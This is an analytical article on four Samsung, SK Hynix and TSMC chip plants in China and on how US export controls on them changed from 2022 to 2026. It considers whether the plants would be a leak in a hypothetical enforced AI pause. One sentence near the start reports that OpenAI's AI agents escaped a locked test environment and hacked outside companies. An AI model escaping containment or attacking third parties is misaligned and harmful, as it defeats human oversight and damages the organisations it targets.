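# Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC Chip Plants in China: Leak, Hostage or Bargaining Chip in an Enforced AI Pause

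## The four plants and what they make

Three Asian chipmakers run large factories in mainland China with American, Japanese and Dutch machines. Samsung Electronics of South Korea has one in Xi'an. SK Hynix, also South Korean, has one in Wuxi and another in Dalian. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has one in Nanjing. If China had not agreed to stop training the most advanced AI systems and a group of chip-supplying states tried to force it to, their own firms' plants there might be a leak in the blockade, a hostage in Chinese hands, or a bargaining chip.

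No enforced AI pause exists. Slowing AI down became a mainstream idea in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,324 signatures when Willison described it in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and their request does not involve coercing another country.

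An enforced pause would go much further. A coalition would stop holdout states (those that have not agreed to the pause) from training frontier AI models, the most capable new ones, by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. The holdout that matters here is China. The coalition would consist of the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose firms dominate the making of chips and chipmaking equipment. Both the pause and the coalition are hypothetical, and these five governments have never acted together in this way.

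### How a fab works

A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. The standard wafer is 12 inches (300 mm) across and holds hundreds of chips, which the machines build together, layer by layer. For a typical layer, one tool deposits a film and another coats it with a light-sensitive lacquer. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the lacquer. An etching tool then removes the film wherever the pattern has left it bare, other tools clean, polish and measure the surface, and the cycle starts again. SK Hynix counts several hundred such steps in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its New York share sale, and newer generations of chip need more.

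A fab's size is usually measured by how many wafers it can start in a month. That number leaves out yield, the percentage of chips on a wafer that work, and how much memory each wafer holds. A newer process packs more memory into the same area of silicon, so a plant that switches to one can ship more memory without starting more wafers. This matters when a government says a plant may keep running but not expand.

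After buying its machines, a fab still needs a steady supply of pure gases and chemicals, as well as spare parts, because the corrosive gases used in etching wear out the tools' inner parts. The toolmakers' service engineers repair and recalibrate the equipment. Each production step has a recipe, a list of settings such as gas mixture, pressure, temperature and time. The chipmaker's process engineers spend months tuning the recipes until the yield is good enough for commercial production. SK Hynix runs its fabs around the clock all year and does maintenance while production continues.

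Much of this support comes from coalition countries. The Korean-owned plants in China rely heavily on etching tools from the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Dalian also uses equipment from KLA, an American maker of inspection tools. ASML of the Netherlands is the decisive lithography supplier and the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China.

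### Logic, DRAM, NAND and HBM

Logic chips do the calculating. They include a computer's main processor and the graphics processing units (GPUs) that train AI models. Logic makers name each generation of their process, called a node, in nanometres. A smaller number means a newer node with more transistors in the same space.

DRAM is a computer's fast working memory. Each cell stores a bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the chip must keep refreshing it. To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), manufacturers stack several DRAM chips, connect them with vertical electrodes that run through the silicon, and place the stack beside an AI processor, which can then read data far faster than from ordinary memory. NAND keeps its data when the power is off and is the main component of solid-state drives. Manufacturers increase its capacity by stacking more layers of cells in one chip. They lay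 down the whole stack and then etch very deep, narrow holes through it, so etching tools matter more in a NAND plant than the finest lithography does.

An AI data centre uses all of these. Its GPUs are made on nodes much newer than 16 nm and packaged with HBM, its servers hold large amounts of ordinary DRAM, and its training data and saved models are stored on enterprise solid-state drives. Those drives have become the largest use of NAND. The research firm TrendForce expects them to take 45% of NAND demand in 2026 and 57% in 2027, according to *三星拟扩大西安工厂先进 NAND 产能、升级 V9 闪存产线，扩大面向 AI 数据中心的 eSSD 供应*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

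The Chinese plants do not make the scarcest parts of this equipment. Korea JoongAng Daily describes the Korean firms' operations there as limited to conventional memory. These plants supply storage and ordinary working memory, which AI servers need in bulk. SK Hynix, which had 56.4% of the HBM market by revenue in the first quarter of 2026, will make DRAM wafers in Korea even for its future American HBM factory, according to The Korea Herald's *Wafers will stay in Korea*.

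### Xi'an: Samsung's NAND

Samsung began production in Xi'an, in north-western China, in 2014 and added a second fab in 2020. Both fabs make NAND. 凤凰网's *三星西安V9闪存月产能拟一年扩至5万片，中国NAND格局生变* (2026) cites a local newspaper's 2019 promise that the second phase would make the city the world's largest flash-memory base. Samsung stopped putting new equity into the site between 2020 and 2023 but has since resumed. In 2025 it invested 465.4 billion won (US$334 million), 68% more than the year before.

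Each Xi'an fab could start 50,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to Seoul Economic Daily figures relayed by IT之家. Samsung's NAND fabs in Korea and China can together start about 300,000, so Xi'an holds a third of the company's NAND wafer capacity. Korea JoongAng Daily gives a higher share, 40% of Samsung's NAND production, as does The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*, a Reuters report of October 2026. Neither report specifies whether this means wafers or bits of storage. TrendForce's estimate, 30% to 35% of output, is closer to the wafer-based figure. A third to two-fifths is a fair range for Xi'an's share.

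The plant's chips had about 200 layers in October 2026. Samsung is now converting the second fab to its ninth generation, V9, which has 286 layers and stores about 50% more on the same area than the previous generation. Reuters' source expected 5,000 V9 wafers a month in December 2026 and 40,000 by December 2027. Korean newspapers reported in November that V9 output was already about 10,000 and would reach 50,000 or more within a year. By their own breakdown, a new line would add 20,000 wafers, and converting 20% to 30% of the older lines in a fab of 50,000 would add 10,000 to 15,000. That brings the total to 45,000 at most, so the 40,000 expected by Reuters' source looks safer.

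Samsung told Reuters that it is not expanding production capacity. A new line of 20,000 wafers fits that statement only if Samsung retires old lines of about the same size. It may well do so, since the Korean press gives the site's total as 100,000 wafers a month both before and after the conversion. The plant will still make more bits of storage. Know-how is also coming from Korea, as Samsung has been sending production engineers from its Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek sites to help at Xi'an since November 2026.

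### Wuxi: SK Hynix's DRAM

Wuxi, about 140 km from Shanghai, is the oldest of the four sites. Hynix opened its first DRAM fab there in 2006, the SK group bought the company in 2012, and a second DRAM fab followed in 2019. SK Hynix has invested tens of trillions of won in Wuxi (ten trillion won is about US$7 billion), including 581 billion won in 2025, double the 2024 figure.

In the second quarter of 2023, SK Hynix cut wafer starts at its Wuxi plant by about 30%. That year it also moved part of the plant back to an old 21 nm process for cheap consumer memory because of the American restrictions. TrendForce expected, in an analysis carried by I-Connect007, that the company would shift its growth to Korea and leave Wuxi with older products for the Chinese market. Growth did shift to Korea, but in January 2024 SK Hynix announced that it would convert Wuxi to a newer process called 1a, and two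 years later it had done so.

DRAM makers label the generations of their 10-nanometre class, from oldest to newest, 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c. When SK Hynix first mass-produced 1a chips in 2021, ETNews, a Korean trade newspaper, reported that a wafer gave about 25% more memory than with 1z. A later ETNews article, which SemiWiki (2026) reproduces in full, says Wuxi can start 180,000 to 190,000 wafers a month and now uses 1a for about 90% of them. Wuxi is therefore by far the largest of the four plants by wafer count, but it is two generations behind the 1c process that SK Hynix is introducing in Korea. The article puts Wuxi at 30% to 40% of the company's DRAM production. Korea JoongAng Daily gives 40%, and TrendForce's *SK hynix's Chongqing Sale Plan Signals a Global Production Reset* (2026) gives 30% to 35% of DRAM capacity.

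SK Hynix built its 1a process around EUV lithography, but Wuxi cannot have EUV machines. The ETNews article, citing unnamed people in the industry, reports that the company does the EUV steps in Korea and the rest of the work in Wuxi, accepting the extra freight and complexity. SemiMedia's *SK hynix completes Wuxi DRAM fab upgrade, enabling advanced 1a process production* (2026), published eight days later, repeats the capacity and share figures but does not mention the work done in Korea, so it does not corroborate that claim.

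Physical evidence makes the account plausible. TechInsights' *SK Hynix D1a EUV 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM Transistor Characteristics*, a teardown of one of the company's 1a chips, locates EUV patterning at only two levels of the chip. A wafer would therefore have to leave Wuxi once or twice in a sequence of several hundred steps, which is awkward but manageable. SK Hynix could instead have developed a variant for Wuxi that replaces each EUV exposure with several exposures on older machines, as the American firm Micron did for its own 1a generation, though none of the reports mentions one. The detour is probably real but not proven. If it is real, Wuxi needs a fab in South Korea, a coalition member, to finish about nine-tenths of its present output.

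### Dalian: from Intel to Solidigm

Intel opened the plant in Dalian, a port in north-eastern China, in 2010 to make supporting chips for personal computers, and began converting it to NAND in 2015. In October 2020 it agreed to sell SK Hynix its whole NAND business, including the Dalian plant, the patents and designs for NAND and solid-state drives, and the research staff. SK Hynix paid US$6.6 billion in December 2021, when it took over the plant, and another US$2.2 billion in March 2025. It put the business into a new American subsidiary, Solidigm. China's competition authorities had to approve the purchase, and Culpium's *What SK Hynix's IPO Prospectus Doesn't Tell You* reports that SK Hynix accepted a legal obligation to keep its prices low in China in return for approval.

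Solidigm is therefore an American company with a Korean parent, and its only NAND factory is in China. It sells drives for data centres, and Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix reportedly playing hardball with Trump admin over 3D NAND fab* identifies Dalian as the only plant in the world that makes the 192-layer "floating gate" NAND inside them. A floating gate is a small conducting island that holds the charge in each cell; most other makers now trap the charge in an insulating film instead. SK Hynix's Korean NAND fabs use a different cell design, so they could not take over the work without new manufacturing recipes.

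SK Hynix wants its Dalian plant to make chips with 240 layers or more. One of Reuters' sources said the company has authorisation for up to 240 and may ask Washington to let it research chips with more than 300 layers there.

The site also has room to grow. SK Hynix finished a second building in 2023, during a slump in memory prices, and left much of it empty. Korean media reported in the summer of 2026 that production there would start in 2027, adding 40,000 to 60,000 wafers a month and raising the site's output by 50%. That implies Dalian now starts between 80,000 and 120,000 wafers a month. The expansion depends on American tools that Washington had not yet licensed as of that autumn, according to Tom's Hardware.

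Estimates of Dalian's share of SK Hynix's NAND business vary more than those for any other plant. Korea JoongAng Daily reports 30% of output. TrendForce's August 2026 estimate was 35% to 40% of capacity, and 凤凰网 cites a TrendForce figure of 40% to 45% of output in November. SK Hynix has no other NAND fab in China, so all three figures describe the same plant. The lowest is the most cautious starting point, but it may understate what the company would lose.

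### Nanjing: TSMC's older logic

TSMC's Nanjing plant is the only one of the four that makes logic chips. TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, and it built the plant to serve Chinese chip designers locally. In 2016 it announced an investment of about US$3 billion and a planned capacity of 20,000 wafers a month, and in 2018 it started volume production at 16 nm. In 2021 its board approved about US$2.9 billion more for 28 nm lines with a planned capacity of 40,000 wafers a month. Cars and household electronics use many 28 nm chips.

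TSMC's Nanjing plant still makes 16 nm and older chips, according to CNA's *US grants TSMC annual licence to import US chipmaking tools into China*, a Reuters report of January 2026. The plant generated about 2.4% of TSMC's revenue in 2024, or a little over US$2 billion. TSMC makes its advanced chips elsewhere, chiefly in Taiwan, and could lose Nanjing without much financial harm, but Samsung and SK Hynix could not lose their Chinese plants so easily.

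### The plants side by side

The three companies also have smaller operations in China. TSMC has an older fab in Shanghai. SK Hynix has a packaging and testing plant in Chongqing and is considering selling a stake in it. In 2020 it decided to move a foundry business, which uses smaller, 8-inch wafers, to Wuxi, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix System IC relocation to China is still ongoing*. In March 2026 SK Hynix employed 11,333 of its 47,639 full-time staff in China.

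The table lists the four main plants. Where estimates of a plant's share differ, it gives the press figure for output first, then an estimate for capacity.

| Plant and owner | Start | Product | Wafers a month | Share of owner's business | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an, Samsung | 2014; second fab 2020 | NAND, about 200 layers (October 2026) | 100,000 (second quarter 2026) | 40% of NAND output (summer 2026); 33% of NAND wafer capacity (second quarter 2026) | The Straits Times, Korea JoongAng Daily, IT之家 |
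| Wuxi, SK Hynix | 2006; second fab 2019 | DRAM, about 90% on 1a (January 2026) | 180,000–190,000 (January 2026) | 40% of DRAM output (summer 2026); 30–35% of DRAM capacity (2026 estimate) | SK Hynix, SemiWiki, Korea JoongAng Daily, TrendForce |
| Dalian, SK Hynix (Solidigm) | 2010 under Intel; SK Hynix since December 2021 | NAND, 192 layers (October 2026) | 80,000–120,000 (implied by summer 2026 reports) | 30% of NAND output (summer 2026); 35–40% of NAND capacity (2026 estimate) | SK Hynix, The Straits Times, Korea JoongAng Daily, TrendForce |
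| Nanjing, TSMC | 2018 | Logic, 16 nm and older (January 2026) | 20,000 planned at 16 nm (2016); 40,000 planned at 28 nm (2021) | 2.4% of revenue (2024) | CNA for product and revenue |

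## How US permission for the plants changed, 2022 to 2026

The four plants rely on American machines, spare parts and engineers, so the US government can limit what they make. Since October 2022 it has restricted them, exempted them for a year, given them standing permission and then replaced that permission with licences that expire every December.

### Why American law reaches a Korean plant in China

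US export controls apply to American goods wherever they are, largely regardless of who owns the factory. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), written and enforced by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cover an American etching machine, its spare parts, its software and the technical knowledge needed to run it. If the machine is on the controlled list, Lam Research needs permission to send it from California to Xi'an, and Samsung needs permission to move it there from Korea, which counts as a "reexport". Passing the machine from one company in China to another is an "in-country transfer", which can also need a licence.

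BIS also claims authority over some goods that never enter the United States. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains the "foreign direct product" rules behind this claim. A product made abroad with no American parts still falls under the EAR if it is the direct result of American software, technology or essential production equipment. Almost every advanced fab uses American tools, so these rules cover a great many chips.

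BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the idea to chipmaking machines themselves. A foreign machine can now fall under US control because it contains a single American chip, and BIS tells exporters to presume that every machine contains one. For most types of tool, the rules apply only to shipments to fabs on a BIS blacklist, which does not include the four plants, although Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that the rules touch virtually every chipmaking tool in the world. BIS also exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which license such machines themselves. So the Dutch and Japanese governments, more than the US government, decide what ASML and the Japanese toolmakers may send to Xi'an or Wuxi.

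Since 12 October 2022, American law has also barred "US persons" from supporting a fab in China that makes certain advanced chips unless they have a licence, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*. The ban applies wherever the person is, even if the goods involved are not subject to US export controls. An American service engineer who recalibrates a machine in Wuxi therefore needs authorisation, just as the machine's exporter does.

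### The October 2022 thresholds

BIS announced its controls on chipmaking in China on 7 October 2022 and phased them in over two weeks. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) quotes Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, on the reasons for them. He said the US had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

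In 2022, BIS set a threshold for each kind of chip and left older chipmaking unrestricted. The table compares those thresholds with what the four plants make now.

| Kind of chip | Controlled from | Plant | Which side of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 16/14 nm or below, or any non-planar transistor | Nanjing | 16 nm lines over it; 28 nm lines under it |
| DRAM | 18 nm half-pitch or less | Wuxi | 1a chips over it |
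| NAND | 128 layers or more | Xi'an and Dalian | Both over it, at about 200 and 192 layers |

In a planar transistor, the channel that carries the current lies flat on the silicon. In a non-planar one, it stands up as a fin, so the gate that switches the current can control it from several sides. TSMC's 16 nm process uses fins and its 28 nm process does not. Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in the memory array, a rough measure of how tightly the cells are packed. BIS has since replaced the DRAM test with new criteria, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

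If a fab in China makes chips beyond any of these thresholds, a supplier needs a licence to send it any item under the EAR for that work, including ordinary parts that otherwise wouldn't need one. BIS said it would presume refusal for Chinese-owned fabs and judge foreign-owned ones case by case. The thresholds also help explain SK Hynix's odd decision in 2023 to move part of Wuxi back to a 21 nm process, which put those production lines outside the controls.

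Case-by-case licensing would still have been slow and risky for plants that take deliveries every day, so in the same month the Biden administration gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC one-year exemptions for their Chinese fabs. RCR Wireless' *US restricts TSMC chip supply shipments to China* (2025) adds that the companies had to disclose key data in return. The exemptions kept the plants running, but NAND and DRAM makers plan process conversions over two years or more, which they could not do with permission that might lapse in twelve months.

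### Validated end-user status

In October 2023 the administration replaced the Korean firms' exemptions with a permission that had no end date, under an existing programme called validated end-user (VEU) status. According to BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), a committee from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce departments and other agencies vets a particular company in a particular place. If the committee approves, BIS publicly lists the company, its eligible sites and the items it may receive. Any supplier can then ship those items to those sites without an individual licence. Items that the US controls for missile technology or crime control reasons are never eligible.

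From 2023, Samsung's Xi'an plant and SK Hynix's Wuxi plant could receive everything subject to the EAR except certain EUV equipment, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. The Dalian plant could receive a narrower range of items and was still listed as Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), although SK Hynix had taken it over in 2021.

TSMC's Nanjing plant received VEU status in 2024. BIS never published the authorisation, so its exact scope is not public, but it reportedly covered key manufacturing equipment and technology.

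SK Hynix announced the conversion of its Wuxi plant to the 1a process three months after the wider permission arrived and had finished it by about the time the permission ended. The largest technical upgrade at any of the four plants therefore took place almost entirely while American suppliers could ship to Wuxi without individual licences. No source proves that the company timed it that way, but a conversion on this scale would have been risky under a one-year exemption.

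### The CHIPS Act limit

Congress imposed a separate restriction through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which offered chipmakers subsidies to build in the United States if they did not materially expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. The Commerce Department capped capacity growth at an existing advanced plant at 5%. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all accepted grants in late 2024, and a company that breaks the condition may have to repay its grant.

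The condition is looser for older chips, which the regulations call "legacy" semiconductors. The official definition, eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor*, includes logic chips of the 28 nm generation or older and DRAM with a half-pitch above 18 nm. Nanjing's 28 nm lines therefore count as legacy production, but its 16 nm lines and Wuxi's 1a lines do not.

The CHIPS Act limit applies to capacity, and a company can make newer chips in the same building without adding capacity. BIS's licensing policy since 2025 is stricter because it also covers upgrades. BIS can relax that policy in a single licence, but it cannot waive a condition that Congress attached to a grant.

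### The revocation of August 2025

On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it was ending VEU status for Samsung China Semiconductor, SK hynix Semiconductor (China) and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian). The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 2 September and took effect on 31 December, which gave the companies 120 days to apply for and obtain licences.

Apart from legal formalities, the rule only deletes three entries from a list. BIS estimated that the change would produce 1,000 more licence applications a year and add 495 hours of paperwork, or 29.7 minutes per form. That estimate leaves out the weeks or months a supplier may wait for an answer, which is what worries fab managers. ArentFox Schiff warned at the time that BIS was already slow with licences and might not approve enough of them by December to prevent disruption.

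American law lets BIS change export controls without following the usual rules of administrative procedure, such as advance notice and public comment. BIS chose the four-month delay itself, and the law would let it cut off the plants' American supplies much faster in a crisis.

BIS set out its licensing policy for the plants in a press release issued the same day as the rule, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), and not in the rule itself. It said that it intended to grant licences for the companies to operate their existing fabs, but that it did not intend to grant licences "to expand capacity or upgrade technology". Because these are statements of intention, BIS can depart from them in individual cases without changing a regulation.

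Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary for industry and security, justified the change by saying the old arrangement had put US firms at a competitive disadvantage, since no American-owned fab in China had the same privilege. BIS called VEU status a "Biden-era loophole". That label fits the broad permissions of 2023, but the programme itself began in June 2007 under President George W. Bush.

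The August rule does not name TSMC, which had no published entry to delete. BIS ended the company's status by private notice. TSMC told Tom's Hardware that the US government had notified it that the Nanjing authorisation would end on 31 December 2025, the same day as the others (*U.S. gov't revokes TSMC's authorization to ship tools to its fabs*, 2025). The estimate of 1,000 applications does not include any for Nanjing.

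Tom's Hardware also reported that BIS would review each shipment to Nanjing with a presumption of denial. This contradicts BIS's statement that it would license existing operations, and events at the end of the year support the agency's account.

### The annual licences

On 30 December 2025, one day before VEU status ended, Reuters reported in an article carried by The Standard that the US had granted Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences to bring chipmaking equipment into their Chinese plants in 2026. TSMC announced its own licence two days later.

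A single annual licence covers a whole plant, so the companies have avoided most of the thousand applications BIS estimated, at least for routine supplies. TSMC said in a statement to CNA that controlled items can go to Nanjing "without the need for individual vendor licenses". As under VEU status, one permission covers many suppliers, and a spare part does not have to wait for its own approval.

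Unlike the earlier permission, the annual licence has quantity limits. *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026) reports that the licence allows SK Hynix certain equipment up to set amounts, and none for upgrading technology or expanding capacity. The amounts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the licence covers only replacement machines or allows some extra.

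The current permission also expires. While the plants had VEU status, Washington could stop the flow of American goods only by making a decision, and for the Korean plants only by publishing a rule. Now the flow stops unless Washington renews the permission, so a delay in the paperwork would be enough to stop it. BIS could restore VEU status just by putting the plants back on the list, because its newest rules leave the general programme in place (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

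The 2026 licences run until the end of the year. SK Hynix was still negotiating its 2027 permits in early November 2026, according to Nam. The 2026 approvals became public only in the last days of 2025, so this is not in itself a warning sign, but the companies enter the final weeks of the year without knowing what they may import in January.

### Upgrades under a no-upgrade policy

Xi'an's conversion to 286 layers and Dalian's planned move to 240 or more are hard to reconcile with BIS's August 2025 statement, because engineers would call both projects technology upgrades. Samsung called its Xi'an project an "upgrade" in a statement to Reuters, and said the project complied with US export rules.

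The Straits Times reported in October 2026 that Reuters could not determine to what extent the US had licensed the equipment for either project. BIS did not answer the question directly and referred Reuters to its 2025 statement. Both companies confirmed that upgrades were under way and said they were consulting closely with Washington.

BIS may have made exceptions to its August 2025 policy. One of Reuters' sources said SK Hynix has authorisation for up to 240 layers at Dalian, which would mean Washington has allowed at least one upgrade. But the authorisation may predate the policy, and BIS may have let it stand.

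Alternatively, the companies may need fewer new American machines than the layer counts imply. They need the annual licence to install American equipment, but a plant's engineers can retune the hundreds of machines it already has to run a newer recipe. Until the end of 2025, Xi'an could also import almost anything except EUV tools without a licence, so Samsung had four months after the announcement to bring in what it would need. Reuters' report contains no evidence of stockpiling, but stockpiling would explain how Samsung could start a conversion in 2026 without a licence that contradicts BIS's stated policy.

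The schedule at Xi'an will show which account is more accurate. The 5,000 wafers a month expected on the new process in December 2026 could be made with retuned machines and equipment already on site. The eightfold increase expected during 2027 probably needs many new etching machines, and if so, it will depend on the 2027 licence.

BIS has been stricter about expanding capacity. SK Hynix wants to fill the largely empty second building at Dalian. Nam reports that this year's licence does not cover the project and that US officials have held up the equipment without formally refusing it. At a meeting in late October 2026, Kessler repeated that he did not want more American equipment to go to China for upgrades or expansion. The question has since become tied to SK Hynix's plans for a factory in New York.

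SK Hynix argues that Washington should allow the project because the company would install tools in an existing cleanroom, the dust-free hall where chips are made, rather than build a new facility. The argument is weak on the ordinary meaning of BIS's statement, which concerns capacity, whether or not adding it requires new construction, and the second building would raise the site's output by about half.

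So far, Washington seems to have tolerated the plants making chips with more layers but resisted letting them process more wafers. This limits the plants less than it appears to, because each wafer of newer chips holds more data.

### The November 2026 rule and Nanjing

All the permissions described so far cover what goes into the plants. Other US rules cover the chips that come out, and BIS tightened these on 19 November 2026 with an interim rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". Most of the rule deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres, but a shorter part on foundries affects TSMC.

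BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule issued in January 2025, introduced a presumption for foundries because they may not know what a customer will use a chip for. If a logic chip uses a 16/14 nm or newer process, or non-planar transistors, the foundry must treat it as a controlled AI chip for data centres unless someone can show otherwise. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, the presumption also applies to transfers within one country, so a chip that never leaves China is not automatically exempt.

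The January 2025 rule left several ways to rebut the presumption. A chip designer that BIS had approved, or that qualified as "authorised", could attest that the chip fell below the performance limits. A packaging company on BIS's approved list could vouch for the finished chip. A foundry could package the chip outside China and other arms-embargoed countries and count its transistors, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025). AI accelerators have tens of billions of transistors, so a low count is good evidence that a chip isn't one.

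In November BIS closed the two packaging routes to designers that are based in China or have a Chinese parent company, and to designers from several other countries. These designers now need approved or authorised status, or a licence. The official list of approved designers contains no mainland Chinese firm, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Mainland Chinese firms cannot get authorised status, because a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that do not include China, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The licence requirement applies whatever the chip's destination.

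Reports differ on how many ordinary chips the presumption covers. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) cites the text of the rule, which ties the presumption to transistor-count criteria. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* reads the rule more broadly, concluding that even a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory is not exempt. A source told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that phone processors, chips for self-driving cars and other consumer chips were all affected.

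TSMC has acted on the broad reading. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company had ordered a halt to affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtains a US licence. Chinese designers can generally still order 28 nm and 40 nm chips, as long as they use no high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

BIS aimed the change at Chinese AI processors. Some Chinese designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November, according to a separate Reuters source. TSMC's Nanjing plant makes nothing that advanced, but it serves Chinese designers and its products fall on both sides of the new threshold. Besides 16 nm and 28 nm chips, it makes 12 nm chips with a refinement of the 16 nm process, according to Tom's Hardware, which also lists car chips, 5G radio components and processors for consumer devices among its products.

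The rule very probably covers the 16 nm and 12 nm chips that the Nanjing plant makes for Chinese designers. It includes transfers inside China, and whether it applies depends on the process and the designer. TSMC's reported instructions are based on the same criteria. The chips fall under American jurisdiction because TSMC makes them with American equipment. However, Reuters' sources did not mention Nanjing, and TSMC said only that it would comply with the new rules where they apply. The plant's 28 nm chips should be unaffected because their process is older than the threshold and planar.

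TSMC's annual licence does not solve this problem, because it lets American goods into Nanjing but does not permit TSMC to supply controlled chips to customers. The plant could have every tool and spare part it needs and still have to turn away Chinese orders for its most advanced products. TSMC could try to fill those lines with designs from approved foreign companies, or accept the loss, since Nanjing contributes little to its revenue.

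The presumption covers only logic chips, so it does not apply to the NAND made in Xi'an and Dalian or the DRAM made in Wuxi. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

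## The view that the plants are a leak

American officials and lawmakers who want tighter export controls tend to see the four plants as a gap in the existing ones. Until the end of 2025, Samsung could install American machines in Xi'an that BIS would probably have refused a Chinese chipmaker. The machines are then in China, where local engineers learn to run them, and some of the chips go to Chinese customers.

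When BIS ended the plants' standing permission in August 2025, it called that permission a "loophole", which suggests a leak. But its argument was about fair competition, and it did not allege that any machine or secret had passed from the plants to a Chinese company.

Members of Congress have made the security case more fully. The longest version is *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a bipartisan report published in October 2025 by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee investigated the five companies that make most of the world's chipmaking equipment: Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron. It found that Chinese buyers spent US$38 billion on their products and services in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. It concluded that bans on named companies hurt those companies but have not stopped China from advancing, partly because Chinese firms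 evade them through new entities.

The committee therefore wants the United States and its allies to restrict sales to all of China. Its proposed ban would cover equipment, components and consumables for making logic chips of 40 nm or newer, NAND with 128 or more layers, and DRAM at roughly 18 nm or below. All four plants make chips in those categories, so the ban would block these sales to them unless the government added an exception.

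The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had pointed to gaps in the equipment rules two years earlier. China's imports of Dutch chipmaking machines had nearly doubled in the first eight months of 2023, to US$3.2 billion, according to a report on the commission's annual review (Taipei Times, 2023). The commission urged Congress to ask the government's auditors to evaluate each year whether the controls worked. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former official who helped develop US export control policy, argued for stronger equipment controls at a House hearing on "loopholes" in November 2025 (McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*). Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expressed a broader worry when commenting on the committee's findings: "China is attempting to rewrite the entire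 supply chain" (ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*).

None of these people was writing about an AI pause, and the committee's findings mostly concern Chinese-owned fabs, but their reasoning still applies. If a coalition tried to halt frontier AI training by denying China chips and equipment, its own firms would already have put large amounts of both in the country.

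A plant could leak in four ways. Its machines are in China, its staff can take know-how to other employers, its orders and technical feedback can help Chinese toolmakers improve, and it sells chips to Chinese buyers. The machines and chips would matter most during an enforced pause, because they add to what China has at that moment. Know-how and better Chinese tools take years to have an effect, so they matter most before a pause or during a long one.

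### Equipment on Chinese soil

The three Korean-owned sites can together start roughly 360,000 to 410,000 wafers a month, which implies a very large stock of machines. A plant could pass a used machine to a Chinese company, or Chinese engineers could take one apart and copy its components. American law can require a licence for a transfer inside China, but American officials cannot intercept a machine there as customs officers can at a port.

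No machine is known to have gone from one of the four plants to a Chinese chipmaker. The known routes are more direct. The committee found that in 2023 and 2024 Lam Research may have shifted some sales from restricted Chinese companies to substitutes that Washington had not yet listed. ARY News names three Chinese chipmakers that became major customers of the toolmakers. The committee's leaders had told the Commerce Department about the three firms' alleged ties to a secret network helping Huawei, and US officials barred exports to them in December 2024.

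According to the committee's figures, Chinese state-owned companies accounted for 69% of the five toolmakers' 2024 revenue in China, or about US$26 billion. Foreign-owned plants and private Chinese firms together accounted for the remaining US$12 billion or so. As long as Chinese chipmakers can order their own machines on that scale, they have little reason to smuggle one out of Samsung's plant in Xi'an.

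An enforced pause would reverse this. The coalition would stop direct sales, and the machines in the Korean-owned plants would become some of the best equipment in China that Chinese companies did not already control. Their value would depend on whether Chinese engineers could keep them running without foreign parts and service. Of the four channels, this one has the least evidence for the leak view today, but it would offer the most plausible case for that view in a pause.

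### Know-how carried by staff

A chip process is hard to copy from the finished chip. Much of its value lies in the recipes and in what engineers remember about earlier failures. The Congressional Research Service lists training for Chinese staff among the parts of the chip supply chain that remain open to China. SK Hynix alone employs more than 11,000 people in China, and any of them can take what they know to another employer.

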